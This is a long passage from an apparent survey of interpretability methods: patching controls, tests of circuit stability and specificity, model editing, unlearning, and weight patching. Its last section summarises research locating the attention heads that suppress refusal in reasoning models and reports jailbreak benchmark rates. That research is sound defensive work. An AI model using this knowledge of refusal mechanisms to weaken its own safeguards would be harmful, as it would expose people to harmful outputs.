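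1. **Run a positive control.** Patch every component at every relevant position. If this does not restore the working run, find out why before going further. The patch may omit a route. In a study of small two-layer models, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), patching both attention layers recovered no more than patching the important one, and the total was still below 1. The rest travelled through the skip connection, which carries information past the attention layer and recovered 0.469 by itself. Sometimes a shortfall is unavoidable. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) transfers internal components from a fine-tuned model to its base model but leaves the base model's input and output layers in place, and so measures recovery against the highest value that the full patch can reach. As a check on the code, replacing an activation with itself should change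 nothing.

2. **Patch in both directions.** Each direction can miss components that the other finds. Count outputs that are neither the right answer nor the original wrong one. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), 12.5% of trials at the best layer for correcting errors ended this way. A patch that merely disrupts the model can look effective if the metric records only the disappearance of the wrong answer.

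3. **Draw the cumulative curve.** Rank the components on the first group of prompts and patch them on the second, doubling the size of the set each time. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads. Continue until the curve reaches the ceiling from the positive control or stops rising.

4. **Patch spans of layers.** A span can reveal neighbouring layers that have little effect separately. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* compares single layers with every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. Ignore spans that include the last layer at the final position, since they always restore the answer.

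5. **Repeat the search with random controls.** Compare the chosen components with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and the inserted activations with random vectors of the same length. If a success at any layer counts for the real patch, it must count for the control too. Activations from the working run of a different prompt are a stricter control, because they are realistic but carry the wrong content. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, matched patches corrected 33.3% of 24 trials and patches from other prompts 12.5% of 48. With so few trials, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* has a clearer result, in which the matched patch beat all 50 such controls in every model.

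6. **Look at each prompt separately.** Record which components rescue which failures, and check whether the same ones recur. An average curve cannot show this.

The combination of results matters more than any single score:

| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Patching everything does not restore the working run | No conclusion about the cause until the researcher explains the shortfall |
| Random patches rescue about as many failures | No evidence of a location |
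| One component reaches the ceiling on most test prompts, and random controls do not | A signal that passes through one place, though it may originate earlier |
| Scores are small but add up to the ceiling, and both directions agree | Many additive contributions |
| Single scores are low, but a small set reaches the ceiling and matched random sets do not | A limited group that shares the cause |
| Noising finds components that denoising misses, and patching them together restores the answer | Several faults that need repair at the same time |
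| Only large sets work, and ranked sets do little better than random ones | A diffuse cause, or a ranking that misses the important combinations |
| Different components rescue different prompts, each almost completely | Several local causes, not one distributed cause |

The patching results for Mistral and Qwen in *Fragile Reasoning* belong in the first row for now. A full patch on the same 60 failures would show whether the procedure can rescue them at all. If it can, a cumulative curve with random controls would then test whether their causes are distributed.

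## Checking that a located circuit is stable, unique and specific

The tests in the previous section can show that a group of components shares a failure. But an analyst who made other reasonable choices might have found a different group, another group in the same model might perform the same function, or the group might matter for almost everything the model does. Researchers have measured all three problems, mostly on circuits for tasks that models perform correctly.

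### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87% by ablating whole heads. The circuit also specifies the connections between heads, so ablating connections at the token positions it names matches the original claim most closely. This test gave a median score well above 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from single prompts instead of averages, and when the ablation covered every token position.

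Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as in the original calculation, gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The second method also gave higher scores for the IOI circuit. Its results for single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. This is a concern for studying failures, because they are often the exceptions.

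Miller and colleagues also found that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. One of their compiled models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the model needs. As a result, the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Three search methods had appeared to make mistakes on two of the compiled models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuit matched the ablation they used.

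*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a looser test can make a circuit look more accurate. Some tests kept only the connections that the paper's circuits had in common, while others kept every outgoing connection from any component involved. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the looser tests, depending on the model.

### One model, thousands of reasonable analyses

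The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' "general logic", and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions. The experiment used GPT-2 small on the IOI task and varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered the analysis plan. One option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the required threshold.

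A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation. It said whether the behaviour lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it contained. If n of the N circuits produce a given statement, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits produce different ones is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

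where the sum covers all the statements. This flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in early layers and called it distributed. The next, with 28.5%, placed it in late layers and called it sparse. Altogether, 49% of the circuits counted as distributed and 38% as sparse, although the model and the task never changed.

Standardising any one choice helped only a little:

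| Choice held fixed | Options planned | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to score connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of the altered prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt format | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if it holds in a large enough share of the defensible analyses. The most lenient registered standard, 80%, is far above 41.1%. A simplified version with only two possible statements reached 73%.

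Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer, because an analyst would notice a thousandfold difference. At equal size, statements about layers alone still differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random sets of connections. The circuits therefore contain some information about location, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably. The results cover one model and one task, and over half of the circuits came from a single metric.

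### How many circuits can explain one behaviour

Stability does not prove that a circuit is the only one that works, because every analyst might find the same circuit and overlook the same alternatives. Testing every alternative is possible only in tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in isolation and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

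They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting their activations, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps could be. Swapping activations between inputs had exactly the predicted effect for 159 of these mappings from algorithm to network, including some for each algorithm.

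Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, so spare capacity may partly explain it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

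Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Using either circuit alone, with all other connections set to zero, the model chose the right name on every test prompt. The team also found a working circuit of only three connections. None of the three was indispensable, since the search still found good circuits when the team excluded any one of them.

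Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads, which take over only after damage, and argue that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. But when they removed the first circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the two mechanisms were independent and each was sufficient, accuracy should have fallen much less. The loss of the 96 shared connections may explain the fall, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is switched off. A circuit that succeeds in isolation could also be relying on a state that the model never enters, as with the dormant pathways described earlier.

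### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Three studies from 2026 appear to disagree about this. Makou and colleagues conclude that differing circuits are interchangeable, and Mahale concludes that they are not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, finds that alternatives exist for some questions and not for others. Each study used a different test:

| Study | What varied | When two circuits count as equivalent |
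|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues | How common the words in the prompts were | Both perform about equally well on the same prompts |
| Mahale | Seven analysis choices | Both are right and wrong on the same prompts |
| Yavuz | Which of 12 selected neurons to patch | Patching either set changes the answer |

Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should continue with D. They ran ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, on prompts with rarer or more common words, and obtained 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, two circuits for different word frequencies shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits for the same frequency, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

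They then took the core shared by all the circuits and added the connections found for only one word frequency. These connections helped on other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on their own frequency. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the performance the core alone lacked.

A positive control showed that the procedure can detect real differences. The team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

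Two of the results for word frequency are weaker than they look. In one test, copying the whole residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another transferred the answer equally well for every pair of frequencies. But in three of the five models, this worked best at the very end of the network, where such a patch is bound to succeed. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words, which may be because the common-word circuits were smaller.

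Mahale asked whether pairs of circuits made the same mistakes, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Circuits agreed on whether the answer was right for 60.3% of prompts, but κ was only 0.015, so agreement was barely above chance. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at this smallest size was about 51%, close to guessing between the two names, so these circuits could hardly be expected to agree. But κ stayed below 0.05 even for the larger circuits, where accuracy reached 95%.

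The copying experiments do not contradict this. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, which is roughly what unrelated mistakes would produce, given average accuracies of 88% to 96% in these models. Two circuits that are each 88% accurate and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. Two circuits can therefore be equally good at a task without failing on the same prompts, and for research on failures, whether they fail on the same prompts matters more than whether they are equally accurate.

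Yavuz used a much looser standard. The test used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question about the main character. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

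Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that one to eight neurons were enough to change the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.

This pattern does not require redundant mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so two sets with no neurons in common can each do so. If it starts at 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. The real effects were close to additive, so a small margin may explain many of the alternatives. Similarly, if a failure is additive, many different repairs can each be enough to fix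 it, even if it does not have many causes.

### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of a single prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit:

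reuse = mean of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the set for prompt i. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit, recorded the drop in accuracy, and subtracted the average drop on the same task when they instead ablated the other five tasks' circuits. They did this with two methods of estimating effects, integrated gradients and relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

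| Components | Estimate | Reuse (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Ablating another task's circuit damaged performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. However, the heads and MLP blocks found only in the addition circuit were fairly specific, and removing them cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Neuron circuits were generally much more specific, but ablating the one for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. They were also less consistent, as most of the neurons that mattered for one prompt did not recur across the task.

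A comparison with random components would not have revealed the lack of specificity, because for most tasks ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These may do general work that every task needs. The choice of estimate changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits found for the same task with the two estimates had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found for different tasks with integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.56.

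Sparse autoencoder features did not resolve the trade-off between specificity and consistency. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. For a distributed failure, analysing heads and MLP blocks may therefore identify components that the model uses across tasks, while analysing neurons may identify a different cause for each prompt.

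A set can also look specific because the test removes something the model always needs. In a separate experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

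The neurons for the two-step questions did better on this test. Their median effect was 152% to 189% of the original logit difference on the question they were located for, and 9% to 18% on a different question. But inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the logit difference considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

### Training a model to use a smaller circuit

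Large circuits are hard to check because the number of subsets doubles with every connection. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains the model to rely on fewer connections. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated importance.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs.
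4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

The experiments covered four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the best circuit a standard method found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

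Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test every subset. Eleven contained no smaller circuit that worked, and the other eight had at least one unnecessary connection. Passing this test shows that a circuit has no unnecessary parts, but a completely different circuit could still work. In the 48 runs where Senthil Kumar ablated every pair of connections, each circuit had at least one interacting pair, so even a small circuit can have effects that single ablations miss.

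The results for specificity are good. After IOI was condensed, a standard search found a circuit for it that was 16 times smaller, while the circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size. Replacing the heads that feed the output with others from the same layers reduced accuracy to chance or below in 30 of 32 combinations. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the method kept 24 heads, 17 of which are in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described. A comparable search of the unchanged model kept 61 heads, including 25 of those 26. The condensed circuit is enough for the task but leaves out part of the known mechanism, including three of the eight backup name movers.

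The small circuit sizes also depend on the ablation. Removed connections still carry activations from a matched prompt with a different answer, so a three-connection circuit that passes this test might not work if the other connections were set to zero. The connection count also leaves out the computation inside each component and in the adapter.

The condensed circuit describes the altered model, which gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples but had 9% higher perplexity on unseen text. In 10 of the 11 combinations where a comparison was possible, the condensed circuit predicted the original model's errors better than an equally large circuit from the unchanged model, which makes it a promising tool for studying failures. But a small circuit after condensation is not evidence that the original failure was concentrated, because the training may have concentrated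 it.

### Minimum controls

These controls are a practical minimum drawn from the studies above. Researchers should apply them to failing prompts that they did not use to find the circuit.

| Check | Minimum controls | Result that counts against the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeat the search on at least three samples of prompts. Change the metric, the ablation and the search method. Compare circuits of equal size, and report results for individual prompts. | The layers or main components change under settings that are equally easy to defend. |
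| Uniqueness | Search again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Test each circuit on the other's prompts, keeping only the selected connections. Compare their mistakes using kappa, and report the original logit difference. | A circuit with little overlap does equally well and fails on the same prompts. |
| Specificity | Ablate a random set of the same size and type, and the circuits for several other tasks. Insert activations from other prompts of the same kind. Measure the damage to other tasks. | Another task's circuit does as much damage, or the effect disappears when the replacement comes from a similar prompt. |

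Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They recommend at least five searches for models with a billion parameters or more. Finding their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, so a researcher with a large model may have to use a faster search method and confirm only the main components by exact patching.

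## Choosing where to repair a model

Even a stable and specific circuit may not be the best place to intervene. Patching shows where changing an activation changes an answer, but a repair has to correct the answers to many prompts, usually through the model's weights. It also has to keep working when prompts are reworded and after further training. Editing experiments suggest that repairs can succeed in many places, including some that patching ranks low, but that they last in fewer of them.

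### Do tracing scores predict which edits succeed?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact they repeated the noise-based tracing of Meng and colleagues, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, and recorded the highest recovery at each layer. They then planted a false answer with ROME, the same team's method for editing one MLP block, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. If p is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

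rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a given layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

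Those two figures are less striking than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so almost all the edits worked and tracing had little variation left to explain. The stronger evidence comes from a wider set of experiments, in which Hase and colleagues varied what the edit had to achieve:

| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make a false answer likely |
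| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gave under noise |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise on the subject | Make the true answer likely despite the noise |

They tried each problem with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over five layers, and with fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance. Much of the variance was left to explain, but adding the tracing scores explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The gain was largest for fact forcing, the problem most similar to the tracing experiment, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the scores to choose one.

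Spreading the edit over several layers did not strengthen the link, and neither did restricting the analysis to facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The mismatch therefore does not arise simply because the facts were too spread out for the edit to cover.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers, because a strong enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have written to the residual stream. They admit that this is puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers around usually ruins it, which implies that it matters where information enters. Their broader explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas an editor needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer.

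Tracing was still useful for coarser choices, such as which token to edit. It highlighted the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The experiments cover only short factual prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Random heads can work as well as chosen ones

The same problem appears with attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model's tendency to repeat common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. They then made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

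The advantage disappeared when the edit was trained instead of computed from average activations. Trained edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but trained edits to 16 random heads often did too. When 24 random heads were then tried one at a time, five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had scored well on the probes.

These edits were less local than they sound. Each one added a vector only through the selected heads, but the size of the addition could depend on the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit to a random head could therefore use information that other heads carried. When someone plans a repair, the design of the edit can matter more than the choice of location.

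### Where a fact enters and where it leaves

If intervening at many locations can change an answer, a developer needs another reason to choose one. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared how well edits at different locations held up, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts such as which sport an athlete plays.

Earlier research had divided this kind of recall into two stages. In the first, called fact lookup, MLP blocks add the athlete's sport to the residual stream at the athlete's name. In the second, called extraction, later heads and MLP blocks read the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues used probes to find the lookup layers, where the sport suddenly became easy to read from the activations. For comparison, they used output tracing, their term for methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching that score components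 by their effect on the final answer. They then fine-tuned the model to give new answers, updating one set of components at a time and keeping the number of parameters in each set about the same.

To see whether the old knowledge was still there, the researchers retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the output-tracing sites recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than any alternative. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of models edited at the tracing sites.

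The relearning result depends on one task, in which the model had to forget 16 or 64 athletes. When the task was to change the answer for every athlete in a sport, relearning half of them naturally revealed the rest. On a more varied set of facts, no edited model relearned anything, though the multiple-choice advantage also held there.

These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changed the answer immediately. Suppose the lookup layers write "basketball" at an athlete's name, and a few later heads copy it to the output. Retraining those heads to write "golf" changes the answer to the usual question, so the edit scores well. But "basketball" is still in the residual stream, where a differently worded question or a little retraining can recover it. An edit to the lookup layers stops "basketball" from entering the stream. Guo and colleagues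 also found that edits at the sites identified by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, which confirmed the earlier doubts about that method.

Patching may still be a useful guide to where to repair a model. Probes were unsuitable for the varied facts, so Guo and colleagues used path patching twice. They first found the components that directly affect the answer, then searched for the MLP blocks that affect it through those components. By measuring effects on an intermediate step, as Mueller did with features for numbered lists, they found sites that a search based only on the output had tended to miss.

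Researchers rarely know where a model stores a given piece of information, so claims about location are hard to check. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, addressed this by storing invented people's details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in known weights. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, stopped the models from giving the details but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the true locations, even a simple method erased the details robustly.

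Precise localisation would therefore be valuable if it were available. But the planted details were unusually easy to separate, because those to forget and those to keep were stored in different weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, a 2026 paper, links the difficulty of unlearning to how much structure the knowledge to forget shares with the knowledge to keep.

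 The paper turns what had been an intuition among interpretability researchers into an experimental finding.

### Circuits move during training

A repair by fine-tuning has a further difficulty, because the training itself can change which components matter. Developers often locate a circuit first, freeze everything outside it and then train what remains. *Navigating by Old Maps* tests whether a circuit found before training is a good guide to what the model will use afterwards. It follows circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through ten passes over the training data, with three measures. Circuit distance adds up how much the effect of each connection has changed:

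distance = Σ |I(e) after − I(e) before|, summed over all connections e

I(e) is the change in the output when the researchers patch connection e. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between the effects measured on two random samples of the data. To measure circuit conflict, the researchers express the circuits for two tasks as logical conditions and count the conditions in the smallest set that cannot all hold at once.

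The table shows results for Mistral-7B on two tasks that depend on a skill and two that depend on factual knowledge:

| Task | Distance, attention (× 10⁻⁵) | Distance, MLP (× 10⁻⁵) | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
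| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention changed more than the MLP blocks in all four tasks, and both changed more in the skill tasks. Circuits changed even when the model already answered every training example correctly. On a task about choosing pronouns, however, the MLP blocks changed slightly more than attention. Some of the apparent change may be noise, since the attention effects were less consistent between samples of the data. Repeating the search on unchanged weights would measure how much of it is noise.

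The practical test compares training the whole model with training only the located components and with training an equal number of random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, both kinds of restricted training beat full training, but the located components had no clear advantage over random ones. Across nine circuit sizes, accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with located components and from 72% to 75% with random ones. Much of the benefit of localisation may therefore come from updating fewer parameters.

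This offers another reading of *CLUE* (2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team. It found that unlearning methods that first locate their targets preserve other abilities better than methods that fine-tune the model without doing so, and attributed the advantage to precise localisation. A comparison of that kind cannot separate the value of the location from the value of making a smaller change. *Navigating by Old Maps* adds the random control for two unlearning tasks, one involving hazardous biological knowledge and the other the skill of continuing a repeated sequence:

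| What the model had to unlearn | Components updated | Error on the unlearned task | Accuracy on a retained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biological knowledge | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biological knowledge | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Sequence skill | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Sequence skill | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Sequence skill | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% |

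Choosing the right components improved forgetting by 2 percentage points for knowledge and 0.3 points for the skill. The paper's explanation is that knowledge lies mainly in MLP blocks, whose role changes slowly, so an old map of them is still roughly right. The direction of the results fits this explanation, but the differences are small and come from one knowledge task and one skill task.

Evidence from a model that handles images as well as text also favours MLP blocks. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) aimed to make the model forget who particular people are. Causal tracing showed a strong peak in attention, yet updating attention barely reduced what the model knew. Updating the MLP blocks with the largest tracing effects removed much of the targeted knowledge and kept most of the rest. Updating random or low-ranked blocks caused strong forgetting only when the knowledge meant to be kept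 collapsed too. Tracing therefore helped to choose among MLP blocks but was misleading when used to compare them with attention. This result is more favourable to tracing than the one Hase and colleagues obtained for individual facts.

To avoid using an outdated map, a developer can fine-tune the whole model, find the circuit in the fine-tuned model, then return to the original model and train only that circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, this improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the retained task. The result supports the idea that the timing of the search matters, but the method saves no effort because the developer must fine-tune the whole model first.

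### Swapping weights to find the source

Sun and colleagues copied weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model to look for the source of a signal. This weight patching can separate a source from a relay. Suppose instruction tuning has taught an early neuron to detect an instruction, and a later head relays the neuron's signal with unchanged weights. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model into the base model restores the signal. Copying the head's weights does nothing, because the head still receives no signal to relay. Copying the neuron's weights restores the signal at its source.

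The score for a component c is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

E(c) = mean of [F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

The prompt stays the same throughout. F measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer points in the direction associated with following the instruction. The researchers obtain this direction by averaging the difference between prompts with and without the instruction. They use this internal measure because no single output token shows whether a long answer obeys an instruction.

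To check whether the early neurons supply the middle-layer heads that activation patching identifies, Sun and colleagues traced the inputs of the top 20 heads backwards. Weight patching had directly found about 35% of the neurons they reached on average, and about 55% for the best-matching head. They also copied the top 5% of heads and neurons selected by each method into the base model. Weight patching's selection restored more of the behaviour than activation patching's, so the source was the better target for this kind of repair.

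Exact weight patching of every neuron took about 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter model, on three consumer graphics cards. A gradient estimate took under half a minute, but its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact ones by 80% in the smaller model and only 49% in the larger. Like denoising, weight patching can also miss both parts of an AND gate, where a signal needs the trained weights of both a neuron and an attention head.

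Weight patching needs a second model that already behaves well, so it suits a failure that appeared after an update, when the developer still has the earlier version. It cannot help with a failure that every available version shares.

### Turning down the heads that suppress refusal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) diagnosed and repaired a safety failure in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. To find out why some of these models comply with harmful requests, they trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at every token of the reasoning.

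In the poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, at about the same level as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the reasoning. The models had apparently detected that the request was harmful, but something suppressed the refusal just before the answer. The drop was larger in deeper layers, and cutting the reasoning short made it smaller.

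To find the cause, Yin and colleagues passed each attention head's output at those tokens through the probe separately. This measures a head's direct contribution to the refusal score, excluding any effect through later layers. Most heads contributed little, but a small number, scattered over the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. They then multiplied the outputs of these heads by a scaling factor, set to zero for full ablation, and adjusted the remaining output to keep its size stable. Removing about 3% of the heads, or roughly 30 in a model with 1,024, brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. Without this removal, the share was between 19% and 38% in the two models they later retrained.

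Yin and colleagues do not recommend this as a finished repair, for several reasons. A head's output can mix signals for many tasks, so removing it may harm unrelated abilities. Other components may compensate for the loss. Ablating too many heads can make the model's text incoherent, and existing software for running models doesn't readily support such changes. Their analysis also focuses on attention heads and leaves the MLP blocks largely unexplored. They treat any output that is not harmful as a refusal, so an evasive or confused answer would count as a success.

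Their preferred repair uses the diagnosis to choose training data. For each harmful prompt, they subtract the final refusal score from its highest level during the reasoning, and fine-tune the model on the prompts with the largest drop. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model, followed by those for a 7-billion-parameter one:

| Training examples | Harmful outputs, JailbreakBench | Harmful outputs, WildJailbreak | General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
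|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

Training on everything produced the safest models but lowered their MMLU-Pro scores by 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points. Training on the 700 selected examples lowered the scores by only 1.0 and 0.7 points, but the models produced harmful outputs somewhat more often. A random set of 700 would be a useful comparison, since the smaller drop may be partly due to training less. The internal measurements informed the choice of training examples but not the choice of which weights could change.

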